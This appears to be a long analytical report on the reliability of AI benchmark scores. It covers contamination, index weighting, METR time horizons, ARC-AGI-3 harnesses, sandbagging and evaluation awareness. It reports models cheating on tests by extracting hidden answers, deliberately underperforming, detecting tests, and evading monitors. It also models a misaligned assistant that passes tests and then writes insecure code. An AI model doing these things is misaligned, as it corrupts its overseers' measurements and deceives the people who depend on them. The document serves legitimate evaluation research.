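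There are still good reasons to believe the SWE-bench findings. The problems in SWE-bench Verified are public, so other engineers can check each fault. The contamination evidence counted against OpenAI's own model, and the July estimate undermined a benchmark that OpenAI had recommended five months earlier. Ho and colleagues, who had less at stake, wrote two months before the February audit that some benchmarks have high error rates, and one of the two Epoch reviews they cited was about SWE-bench Verified.

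The percentages are less certain than the faults themselves. In February OpenAI examined only 138 problems that one of its models often failed, so the 59.4% fault rate it found there doesn't apply to the other 362. Tests that are too lenient would mostly be among the problems the model passed, which the audit didn't cover. An independent team could check the SWE-bench Pro figure by examining 50 randomly chosen public tasks. If 30% are broken, the team should find about 15, with a margin of error of 13 percentage points, which is enough to tell a serious problem from a minor one. The team could also recalculate every developer's score without the disputed tasks to show who gains from removing them.

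### Who decides what an index measures

*The Benchmark Ceiling* argues that developers have a reason to influence tests long before anyone audits them. In its model, a question's power to separate the best systems is

discriminating power = φ(θ − c) × (1 − z),

where θ is the question's difficulty, c is the capability of the leading systems, and z is how far the question has leaked or developers have trained towards it. The function φ is highest when difficulty matches capability. As systems improve, only the hardest questions remain useful, and few people can write them. Whoever pays for those questions receives only part of their value to society, so private funders pay for too few.

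The paper supports the claim about scarcity with pay data on more than 1,000 professionals from micro1, a platform that hires experts for AI training and evaluation. The premium over workers' usual pay was about 28 percentage points higher for the hardest quarter of tasks than for the easiest quarter. This fits the argument, but the data cover training work as well as evaluation, so they are weak evidence of what a good benchmark question costs.

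The model then lets a developer i spend effort on changing the weight of question j:

weight of j = original weight + λ × effort × a_ij,

where a_ij shows whether the question suits the developer's strengths and λ is how easily the benchmark's makers give way. The incentive grows with λ and with the rewards for a high score. The weights need not change openly. A developer could get the same result by helping to decide which skills enter a test, or when an unfavourable test retires.

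Astra and Fable 5.1 were level overall in version 4.3 of the Artificial Analysis index, so a little influence over the weights could have put one ahead. Astra led by 7 points on Terminal-Bench 4.0, and Fable 5.1 did better on SciCode, a test of scientific programming. Each test had a weight of 10%. Giving all 20% to Terminal-Bench would have moved the comparison by at least 0.7 points in Astra's favour. In version 5.0.1, a quarter of the weight belongs to tests made by companies with related products. Cognition, which sells a coding agent, made FrontierCode; Zapier made AutomationBench; and Surge AI, which sells training data to developers, made GDP.pdf. None of this is evidence of bias. *The Benchmark Ceiling* proves that, under its assumptions, the incentive to sway a test exists, but it offers no measured case of a developer doing so.

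The paper recommends keeping live questions secret while publishing how the makers chose and checked them. Publishing the procedures seems sound, but the case for secrecy is less complete because the model leaves out the benefit of letting outsiders find mistakes in published questions.

### Broad order, small gaps and separate skills

Scores on different benchmarks tend to rise together. Ho and colleagues' single capability number explained, on average, 71% of the variation in scores on benchmarks with more than 25 scores, and 81% on those with more than 40. The number was estimated from these same scores, so the percentages don't show how well it would predict new ones.

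A better check uses METR's time horizons, the length of task a model can complete. Ho and colleagues fitted a line to about 60% of the models METR had measured and used it to predict the time horizons of the rest. Their capability number explained 85% of the variation in the held-back models, on a logarithmic scale, while the typical single benchmark explained 62%. SWE-bench Verified did worse than guessing the average. The held-back group had only about ten models, but the result suggests that combining tests helps.

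High correlations between scores don't show that their errors are independent, though. If every developer trained its models on exam-like problems, all the scores would rise together, and the method would count the increase as capability. The correlations also come from models that vary very widely in capability. Suppose capability has a standard deviation of 10 points across all models, and the index's error has a standard deviation of 3. True differences then account for 92% of the variation in the index. Among leading models, if the standard deviation of capability is only 2 points, they account for 31%.

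Leading models are often that close. Epoch AI puts OpenAI's o1 at 142.7 (interval 140.9 to 143.7) and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro at 144.6 (142.6 to 147.3). The intervals overlap, so a buyer shouldn't put much weight on the 2-point gap. The best score on the index has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so each interval spans roughly two to four months of progress. Epoch AI reports that GPT-4 led the index for about a year and that the next longest lead, o1's, lasted a little over three months. GPT-4's lead was long enough to be clear, but most later leads lasted only about as long as the months of progress that the intervals span.

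The long-term trend is much easier to see, because a rise of 14 points a year soon exceeds an error of 2 or 3 points. Changes in the trend are harder to detect. Ho and colleagues' data show progress nearly doubling in speed from about April 2024, but when they applied the same detection method to simulated data with no acceleration, it falsely detected acceleration 38% of the time on average. METR's time horizons also grew faster in 2024, which supports the finding, though less than a fully independent measure would. Both measures would have sped up if developers had begun to train harder for the kinds of task that both use.

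An index also hides differences between skills. In Raschka's copy of the version 5.0 results, Mistral Large 4 has an overall score of 26, but scores 41 for knowledge work, 32 for general questions, 19 for coding and 13 for science. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, which requires understanding images, while Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench. Someone who needs a model for one job should look at the tests for that job, or at a narrower index such as those Epoch publishes for mathematics and software engineering.

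Developers can assess AI capabilities in more detail than their customers can. According to the online summary *Epoch AI*, Anthropic runs its own version of the ECI on about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Few results link those benchmarks to the public ones, so outsiders can't directly compare Anthropic's figures with Epoch's.

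## One model, several scores: METR on GPT-5.6 Sol and ARC Prize on GPT-6 Astra

The Epoch Capabilities Index estimates how hard each test is from the models' scores, whereas METR times skilled professionals on its tasks. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues, 2025) introduced the resulting measure, the 50% time horizon, which is how long people typically take on tasks that a model has a 50% chance of completing. The paper put the time horizon of OpenAI's o3 at about 110 minutes.

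A time horizon, measured in hours, is easier to picture than an index value, but it depends just as much on choices that readers rarely see. In June 2026, METR calculated three time horizons for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol from one set of test runs, ranging from about 11 hours to over 270. In September, ARC Prize, the organisation behind the ARC-AGI puzzles, gave GPT-6 Astra scores of 62.7% and 99.9% on the same benchmark on the same day.

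### From task lengths to a time horizon

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a computer can check the results. METR hires professionals who average about five years' experience, generally gives them the same instructions and tools as the model, and asks them to work as fast as they can. A task's length is usually the geometric mean of the professionals' times on successful attempts, so attempts of 2 and 8 hours give a length of 4 hours. METR then runs the model six times on each task, with a limit on tokens and time.

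The last step, as Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains, is a logistic regression of success on the logarithm of human time. One way to write the fitted curve is

P(success on a task of length t) = 1 / (1 + (t/H)^β),

where β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. H is the 50% time horizon, because the formula gives one half when t equals H. If H is 10 hours and β is 1, the model should succeed on 91% of one-hour tasks, 50% of ten-hour tasks and 33% of 20-hour tasks. It would reach 80% only on tasks of up to 2.5 hours.

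The average doesn't show how much results vary between tasks. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always completed about a third, never completed another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR also warns that the people it times start with no knowledge of the project, so a two-hour task is closer to two hours' work for a new hire than for an experienced employee.

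The times that humans take to complete the tasks are also uncertain. The pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, recalculated the horizons with this uncertainty included. A systematic error in the human times as large as the typical difference between people would multiply or divide the horizons by 2.3, turning 11 hours into 26 or 5. But the horizons' doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, as expected when an error shifts all the models together and leaves the trend almost intact. METR may also have given the harder tasks to more skilled people, a bias that remains untested.

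*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) tests the assumption that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Using results from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, Fithian finds that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes of human time but rises fairly steadily elsewhere. Moving from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is therefore much easier for AI than moving from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, though both are tenfold increases.

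For the strongest models, the main problem is a shortage of tasks they can't do. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, explains that METR needs both successes and failures to bracket a model's capability. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, so METR's 12-hour estimate of its time horizon had an interval of 5 to 66 hours. Since May 2026, METR has warned that its task suite can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

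### Three ways to count cheating

METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol before its release and found that it often cheated. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in Sol than in any public model it had tested on ReAct, one of its standard harnesses, but didn't publish the rate.

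METR normally counts cheating as failure. An invented example shows why this choice matters so much. A test suite contains only one-hour and 16-hour tasks. A model succeeds in 90% of its runs on the short tasks. In 20 runs on the long ones, it succeeds without cheating 8 times, fails 6 times and cheats 6 times. With only two task lengths, the fitted curve passes exactly through both success rates. The table compares the example with METR's real estimates.

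| How cheating counts | METR's estimate for Sol | METR's 95% interval | Long-task successes in the example | Time horizon in the example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | 8 of 20 | 10 hours |
| Not at all (runs discarded) | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | 8 of 14 | 24 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Not given | 14 of 20 | 91 hours |

Relabelling six runs multiplies the horizon in the example by about nine. When the model succeeds on most of the longest tasks, the curve has not yet fallen to 50% where the data end, so the horizon is an extrapolation. More successes flatten the curve, so it has to extend further to reach 50%. Two more successes would raise the lowest figure from 10 hours to 16, but the highest from 91 hours to about 1,800.

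Each way of scoring the cheating runs relies on a guess about what the model would have done if it hadn't cheated. Counting them as failures assumes it would have failed every time, and counting them as successes assumes it would have succeeded every time. Discarding them assumes it would have succeeded as often as in its honest runs on similar tasks. That is probably too generous if the model cheats mainly when it is stuck. But some models may cheat because it is quicker, in which case 11.3 hours is too low. Undetected cheating would make that estimate too high.

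Discarding the runs also left METR with no data for several of the most informative long tasks. The resulting interval extends to 11,400 hours, or more than five years of full-time work. METR concluded that none of the three figures was a robust measurement of Sol's capabilities. If METR closed the loopholes it knows about and reran the affected tasks, it would have data in place of the guesses.

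Although METR had no usable time horizon for Sol, it judged that the model was not significantly beyond the best existing models, could not fully automate AI research, and did not meet the "Critical" threshold for self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework. METR based this on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. This is reasonable, but using OpenAI's scores makes the assessment less independent of the developer, and an argument from the trend would tend to miss a sudden jump in capabilities.

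### What METR saw and what readers could question

OpenAI gave METR the final version of Sol and a "railfree" version, presumably one with fewer safeguards. METR could read the model's raw reasoning. OpenAI also supplied a setup guide for its coding harness Codex, information about incidents inside the company, and updated answers to a METR questionnaire about risk.

METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the report. METR says the two organisations informally understood that this review was only to protect confidential information, and that the review did not change METR's conclusions or tone. But OpenAI could legally block conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information, so METR told readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

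Even without the transcripts, a reader could have questioned the highest figure, because it is far beyond METR's 16-hour limit and far above the trend. METR's original chart showed horizons doubling every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review. At that rate, Claude Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon in February would lead to a horizon of about 24 hours by June. Reaching 270 hours would take four and a half doublings in the time usually needed for one. The middle figure is also beyond the limit, and its wide interval shows that it is very uncertain.

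Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that the lowest figure, 11.3 hours, is roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6's and below Claude Mythos's. If METR had published only that figure, with its interval of 5 to 40 hours, it would have looked normal and readers would have had little reason to doubt it. Yet the interval assumes METR's labels are correct, and it contains neither of the other two estimates. Outsiders were therefore least able to detect the weakness of the most believable figure, and they know about it only because METR chose to publish all three.

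METR has since changed its tests. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published new results in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Newsroom America reports that METR added more open-ended tasks, as well as much longer ones that should make it easier to find the limits of strong models. In one open-ended task, models designed new AI evaluations for METR's researchers to score. The researchers found none of the evaluations useful, though they rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar". A task like this has no hidden answer key for a model to extract, but the score depends on the judgement of METR's staff, which outsiders can't easily check either.

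### ARC-AGI-3: a harness that forgets and one that remembers

ARC Prize's two scores for GPT-6 Astra differed because the model was tested with different equipment. ARC-AGI-3 consists of unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions. A player has to explore, work out the rules and the goal, and then plan a series of moves. Anyone can play 25 of the games online. The main scores came from a "Semi-Private" set, which is not public and which ARC Prize runs itself, according to the software vendor MindStudio. As with FrontierMath, the developer still receives the questions when its model takes the test.

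The score depends on how many actions a player needs compared with people. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes tests on about 500 members of the public. The baseline for each level is the median number of actions among those who finished it. ARC Prize says that humans can solve 100% of the games, but OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games under the benchmark's scoring rule. Astra's 62.7% would therefore seem well below human level to a reader who takes 100% as the human score, but above it to one who takes 48%.

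ARC Prize tested Astra with two harnesses. The Standard harness supplies everything needed to play each game and lets the model carry forward notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next, and when the history grows too long, it replaces earlier material with a summary (compaction). *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter* (Buntz, 2026) reported the scores from both harnesses on 3 September. The next table gives the results by reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model thinks before it acts.

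| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Approximate cost, Standard | Approximate cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

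Each published headline score is the best of the six in its column, and the two come from different effort settings. Changing the harness adds 36 percentage points at maximum effort and about 80 at low effort. Effort makes little difference once the model can keep its reasoning. Keeping the reasoning also saves money, presumably because the model doesn't have to work out the game again before each move.

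OpenAI had made this argument before Astra's release. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, July 2026) reports that the official harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. Retaining the reasoning and adding compaction raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3% and cut output tokens to about a sixth. OpenAI trains and deploys its models with retained reasoning, so it recommends that assessors test them that way too.

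OpenAI has an obvious interest in the higher score, but ARC Prize's own tests of Astra support OpenAI's explanation. The Standard harness may also favor some models over others. A model trained to rely on its earlier reasoning loses more when a harness discards that reasoning than a model trained to write itself good notes. Using the same harness for every model can therefore put some at a disadvantage, and the size of that disadvantage may be a poor guide to how they perform for customers.

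ARC Prize considers the two scores to measure different things. The Standard harness compares models from all providers under the same minimal conditions, and ARC Prize believes a future artificial general intelligence should be able to solve the games that way. The Provider Adapter harness measures how well a model does with the features its developer built for it. ARC Prize now publishes both scores and labels them clearly. It calls Astra a step change in capability but does not claim the model is a general intelligence, because the games have fixed rules and clear goals that most real problems lack.

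If capability means what a system can do when properly equipped, 99.9% is the better measure of Astra's on these games. For a comparison with another company's model on the Standard harness, 62.7% is the right figure. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* recounts how widely the press confused the two, comparing Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8% on the Standard harness. That comparison gives a gap of 92 points, but the gap is 55 points when both models use the Standard harness. The Next Web had made the same mistake.

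The Next Web's headline goes too far in the other direction. Sol reached only 38.3% on the public games with the same two features switched on, so the harness alone can't account for Astra's score. Astra also did far better than Sol without those features.

OpenAI claimed at launch that Astra had reached the ceiling of ARC-AGI-3 with a score of 99.9%. OpenAI also quoted ARC Prize's Greg Kamradt, who said Astra had beaten the human baseline for efficiency on 96% of levels. The quotation doesn't mention a harness, but ARC Prize's report shows that the 96% came from the Provider Adapter harness.

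There has to be some limit on what a harness may add. ARC Prize also tested Astra in a third harness, PRO-LONG, which let the model write and run its own programs. For a maze game with guards, Astra wrote one program to find routes, another to handle combat and a third to predict patrols. ARC Prize treats those results as the joint performance of the model and its tools, since the people it tested couldn't run code. The Provider Adapter is easier to defend, because human players also remember what they were thinking a move ago. Its drawback is that ARC Prize can't see the hidden reasoning that the model carries forward, whereas it can read the notes in the Standard harness.

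### What a rating has to state

OpenAI advises assessors to begin a report with the claim it is testing. It recommends using the strongest credible harness to measure the most a system can do. For comparisons between systems, it recommends fixing the tasks, scoring and budget, and using either one harness for all systems or a standard set of harnesses chosen beforehand. Following this advice would have made the two Astra scores hard to confuse.

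A report should also state the computing budget, since some scores are only lower bounds, as the AI Security Institute's hacking exercises showed. OpenAI suggests reporting the expected cost per success when repeated attempts are possible. If a system succeeds in 10% of attempts and each attempt costs $50, a success costs about $500, which may be cheap for an attacker even though 10% looks like a poor score.

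The following table shows how far the two assessors' reports supply what a reader needs.

| Information | METR on GPT-5.6 Sol | ARC Prize on GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring rule | Definition of cheating and results under three treatments | Number of actions compared with the human median |
| Harness | Apparently ReAct | Both harnesses named and described |
| Computing budget | No limit given | Cost at each of six effort settings |
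| Excluded or relabelled runs | Examples, but no count | None mentioned |

The missing count of cheating runs in METR's report matters most, because the estimate depends heavily on them. METR could publish the number of honest successes, failures and cheating runs for each range of task lengths without revealing any task. Readers could then fit the curve under their own assumptions, as they can in the invented example using only the 90% success rate and the counts of 8, 6 and 6.

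Counts would not show whether METR had labelled the runs correctly. To check the labels, a second assessor would have to read a sample of the transcripts in confidence. If the second assessor decided that even one of the six cheating runs in the example was an honest success, the lowest estimate would rise from 10 hours to 13.

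## Systems that may recognise a test and hold back

Sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, makes a system's scores too low, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating made its scores too high. Underestimates matter most in tests of dangerous capabilities, because a developer may release a system with fewer safeguards if it scores low on them.

Evaluation awareness is a system's recognition that it is facing a test. This recognition makes sandbagging easier but can also prevent it. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) reproduces a case in which Claude 3.7 had read that a high biology score would block its release. The model's written reasoning included a plan to give some wrong answers, followed by a remark that the situation looked like a test of ethics. It then submitted correct answers.

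Weak elicitation also produces low scores, but an assessor can raise those with better tools, better prompting or more computing power. A sandbagging system could still score low with all of these. Someone who sees only the score can't tell either case from a real lack of ability.

Words such as "deliberate" needn't imply that a system has desires. Kovařík and colleagues compare the problem to Volkswagen's diesel cars, whose software detected emissions tests and switched to a cleaner mode. A test misleads in the same way if an AI system only behaves as if it were reasoning about the assessor.

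### Why more low scores may not help

Suppose that a system has a 50% chance of being capable of some dangerous task. An incapable system always scores low on a test of it, and a capable one that tries scores low 5% of the time. Let h be the probability that a capable system holds back on every test. After n low scores,

P(capable) = L / (L + 1), where L = h + (1 − h) × 0.05^n.

L is the probability that a capable system gets n low scores in a row. If capable systems never hold back, L is 0.05 after one test, and the chance that the system is capable falls to 4.8%. If the probability that a capable system holds back, h, is 0.2, L is 0.24 after one test and the chance that the system is capable falls to 19%. Two more low scores reduce it only to about 17%.

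An example with 200 systems, half of them capable, shows why. Of the 100 capable systems, 20 hold back on every test and so look the same as the 100 incapable ones. Further tests can identify the other 80, but 20 of the 120 systems that score low every time (16.7%) will still be capable. The next table compares this case with one in which a system holds back at random on a fifth of tests. All these numbers are invented for illustration.

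| Low scores in a row | Never holds back | 20% chance of holding back on every test | Holds back at random on 20% of tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.8% | 19.4% | 19.4% |
| 3 | 0.01% | 16.7% | 1.4% |
| 10 | Almost 0 | 16.7% | Almost 0 |

Three assessors running one test each would learn no more than one assessor running all three, because a system that holds back on every test would mislead them all in the same way. A different kind of test might help if it made holding back less likely. If the chance of holding back fell from 20% to 2%, repeated low scores on the new test could bring the chance that the system is capable down to about 2%. A single high score would show that the system is capable, because in this example incapable systems never get one.

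### Testing as a game

Kovařík and colleagues argue that assessors should design tests for systems that may respond strategically, and that game theory can expose weaknesses in safety claims based on tests. In their main example, a company has a coding assistant that may be "misaligned", meaning that it would rather write insecure code once in use. The company initially thinks there is a 50% chance that the assistant is misaligned. It runs 1,000 tests and releases the assistant for 10,000 tasks only if every test produces secure code. These tests measure what a system tends to do. In a test of dangerous capability, a low score would be the equivalent of secure code.

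The value of a pass depends on what the company assumes about a misaligned assistant. The 27% below follows from the model's numbers by Bayes' rule.

| A misaligned assistant | Chance that it passes all 1,000 tests | Belief that it is misaligned after a pass |
|---|---|---|
| Writes insecure code on 1% of tasks, whether tests or not | 0.004% | Below 1 in 20,000 |
| Recognises every test | 100% | 50% |
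| Can't tell tests from use, and chooses its best rate of insecure code | 37% | 27% |

In the last row, the assistant gains only from insecure code that it writes after release. If it writes insecure code with probability p on each task, its expected gain is

(1 − p)^1,000 × p × 10,000,

which is highest when p is 1/1,001. It then has a 37% chance of passing and, if released, writes insecure code about ten times. With 10,000 tests, the best p falls to 1/10,001. The chance of passing is still 37%, but the assistant would write insecure code only about once. The extra tests reduce the harm without making it any easier to catch a misaligned assistant.

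These results depend heavily on the assumptions. If a secure answer were worth even a thousandth as much to the assistant as an insecure one, its best strategy in this model would be to never write insecure code. Kovařík and colleagues present their models as basic illustrations and warn against treating results about a model as results about reality.

They also consider an assistant that can only sometimes tell whether it is being tested, because each task contains either no clue or one that proves whether it is a test. If real tasks often contain a clue, a task without one is probably a test. The assistant's best strategy may then be to write secure code until it sees proof that the task is real, and it would pass 1,000 tests as easily as ten. If tests usually contain a clue, a task without one is probably real. The assistant may then misbehave on a test that contains no clue and be caught,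 so running more tests helps only in this second case.

A tester also has to recognise bad behaviour. If some insecure code looks secure to the company, a misaligned assistant has no reason to write secure code, even in a test. An assessor who can't tell a deliberate mistake from an honest one has a similar problem.

Kovařík and colleagues point out that even if a system recognises every test, a success still shows that it can do at least that much. A failure doesn't establish the system's limit, because it may have held back. Sandbagging is therefore a smaller problem for a buyer who wants to know whether a system can do a task than for a regulator who wants to know that it can't.

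Kovařík and colleagues call for models fitted to particular uses, with realistic costs of testing and realistic limits on what assessors notice. They suggest borrowing from information design, the part of economics that includes Bayesian persuasion. The assessor would be the sender, choosing what the system can learn about its situation. But existing theory usually assumes that players remember their earlier moves, while a deployed copy of an AI system may not remember its tests. They also ask whether more capable AI will help assessors build realistic tests faster than it helps systems recognise them.

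### How well models recognise tests

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026), a study with two authors from the UK's AI Security Institute, measured how well 12 models could tell tests from real conversations. Each model was shown transcripts from a collection of 413 tests and 333 real conversations, and asked questions such as whether the interaction served a practical purpose or an assessment. A model's score is the probability that it rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation, so guessing would give 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. In each of the three commercial families, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, the newest model scored highest.

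A score of 0.89 corresponds roughly to recognising 80% of tests while mistaking 20% of real conversations for tests. In the example with h = 0.2, suppose that systems inclined to hold back do so only on tests they recognise, and that they recognise each test independently with probability 80%. The chance that the system is capable would then be 9.6% after three low scores and 2.4% after ten. More tests would therefore help, provided that different tests don't share the same telltale signs.

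The scores are uncertain. Li and colleagues found that the ranking could change depending on which AI model had written the replies in the real conversations, and that questions that worked well for one model could work badly for another. The real conversations come from public sources and may not resemble a developer's actual traffic. A model could also sandbag on this test by pretending not to recognise the other tests. The Decoder's *AI models can spot when they're being tested and act differently*, about an earlier benchmark, reports that most models overestimated their own accuracy.

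Asking a model whether it is being tested shows whether it can recognise a test, but not whether it considers the possibility unprompted. In March 2026, OpenAI reported on its o3 model's written reasoning during an early stage of training, before any safety training. On alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends, the share of runs that mentioned such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%, although this stage didn't train the model on alignment tests. On capability tests, the share stayed at zero. Reasoning about grading and oversight more generally, such as whether hidden checks would run later, increased on both kinds of test.

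A model may also recognise a test when its written reasoning shows no sign of it. On one alignment test, written reasoning about grading or oversight fell from 54.9% of runs at the end of an early stage of o3's development to 2.7% in the released model. OpenAI couldn't yet say whether the model had stopped reasoning this way or had only stopped writing it down.

Anthropic tries to avoid this problem by examining a model's internal activity. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, quotes Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos 5.2, in which recognition of a test appeared to shape a concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 32%, 35% and 36% for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic doesn't report whether the model's behaviour became better or worse, or by how much, so readers can't use the 43% to correct any other result.

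Other developers' models also show signs of recognising tests. thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI as finding more evaluation awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra. Constantin (2026), in *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*, reports Neo Research's finding that Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro can do so. According to *Where we are on evaluation awareness*, a forum post, Apollo Research saw so much evaluation awareness in early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 that it expected to learn little about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments.

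### What recognition changes

The best evidence on behaviour comes from an OpenAI study, *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026). It tested whether six models respect warnings they meet during a task, and compared the results with their behaviour in similar real situations. All six did worse on the test than in real use, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). The models' reasoning mentioned a test in 57.0% to 83.7% of test runs, compared with 4.6% to 23.5% of real cases.

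Hsu and Arnesen attribute the gap to what the models thought the test measured. Infobae reports that runs succeeded 61.3% of the time when the model's reasoning identified the right purpose. When the model mistook it for a test of resisting malicious instructions, runs succeeded 22.8% of the time, presumably because the model treated the warnings as a trick. In a separate experiment, telling a model it was being tested made no significant difference, but stating the right or wrong purpose changed the results substantially. The test cases only approximately matched the real ones, and the study covers safety behaviour in six models, so it doesn't show how recognising a test affects capability scores.

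A small experiment on a newer model seems to give a different result. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task with an obvious opportunity to cheat. Adding a line saying the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour cut the share of runs with cheating from 34% to 7%. For Fable 5.1, the same line cut it only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the work very tentative, and chose this line because it had the clearest effect in earlier tests. The line also hints at what the benchmark measures, so the result may still fit Hsu and Arnesen's explanation.

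A test that misjudges how often models misbehave may still rank them correctly. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports that models that scored better on the warnings test also tended to do better in real use. It adds that a test that looked realistic to one generation of models may look artificial to the next. A drop in scores between generations could therefore mean that the newer models are better at recognising the test, that they behave worse, or both.

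There is less evidence about sandbagging itself. In one test, OpenAI told o3 that a high score would have an unwelcome consequence, such as blocking its release. Deliberate underperformance rose from 1.7% of runs at the end of the early training stage to 10.8% in the released model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that when researchers instructed Astra to evade the company's monitors, it could underperform on tests without being detected. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise led by the UK's AI Security Institute in which auditors judged which of five models were underperforming. They classified only one correctly at first and two after gaining more access, which is no better than guessing.

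### Reasons for doubt

Much of this evidence comes from systems that researchers had instructed or trained to underperform, including those in the institute's exercise. Such studies show that assessors could miss sandbagging, but not how often it happens. Nobody told o3 to underperform, but the test gave it a reason to. Its 10.8% is a share of runs, not of systems. If the runs were independent, the model would not hold back in about nine of ten attempts at the same question, and the assessor would soon see what it could do. This resembles the last column of the first table, where repeated tests solve the problem. None of these studies found a released model that held back consistently without being instructed or trained to.

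Recognising a test doesn't show an intent to mislead either. Students know when they are sitting an exam, and most try harder because of it. Li and colleagues found that leading models readily identify common benchmarks as tests, yet such models keep setting records on benchmarks. Hsu and Arnesen's models looked less safe when tested. A wrong guess about the test's purpose explains that result better than an attempt to deceive the assessors.

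But these points are less reassuring for tests of dangerous capabilities. A high mathematics score has no drawback for a system, while a high score on a biological weapons test may delay its release or bring closer monitoring. Kumari reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that Anthropic sees both as possible motives for sandbagging. GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol did slightly worse than their predecessors on some biology tests, and thezvi mentions sandbagging as a worry. Ordinary variation or a change in training could also explain the drop, and the scores alone can't show which is right.

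Kovařík and colleagues argue that successful sandbagging might leave no evidence, in reply to people who would wait for more. This is a fair reason to look for sandbagging, but not to assume that it is common, since the same argument would apply to any hidden fault. In the example with low scores, the conclusion depends heavily on how likely sandbagging is thought to be. Someone who thinks there is a 1% chance that a capable system holds back on every test would put the chance that a system is capable at 5.6% after one low score, barely above the 4.8% without sandbagging. After many low scores, that chance would be 1%, which might satisfy a regulator for some risks but not for the most serious.

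Records of real use could improve the estimate, because a system has less reason to treat real work as a test. OpenAI acknowledges that outside evaluators generally can't see these records, since users' conversations are private. Hsu and Arnesen, for example, relied on anonymised records from OpenAI's coding tool Codex. A single record of a system carrying out a dangerous task would prove that it can, but even with full access, finding no such record would be weak evidence that it can't if few users had tried.

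## Outside assessors with confidential access to developers

Developers give some outside assessors confidential access to unreleased models, models with some safeguards switched off, reasoning traces and internal records. This access could make ratings more accurate, but the developer decides who gets it and often has a say in what assessors publish.

### What the assessors see

Anthropic and OpenAI agreed in 2024 to give the US AI Safety Institute access to their major new models before and after release, according to FedScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic enter AI agreements with US AI Safety Institute*. The institute has since become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI systems* (2025) describes CAISI's work on ChatGPT Agent, a system that operates a computer for its user. Early access let CAISI study how OpenAI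 had built the system. CAISI later found two weaknesses in the released version and at first thought attackers couldn't use them. After more work, it combined them with a method for hijacking AI agents, and the full attack succeeded about half the time. An assessor with less time might have stopped at the first conclusion.

The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested OpenAI's protections against biological misuse. According to TMCnet's *OpenAI Deepens Security Partnerships with US CAISI and UK AISI*, UK AISI received prototypes, internal policies, models with some protections lifted, and access to the reasoning of the models that monitor users' requests.

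Switching off safeguards lets assessors measure the capability of a model that would otherwise refuse dangerous requests, but also makes testing riskier. OpenAI (2026) disclosed that recent models had acted beyond the intended limits of hacking tests run by two outside testers. Some such tests use lowered safeguards.

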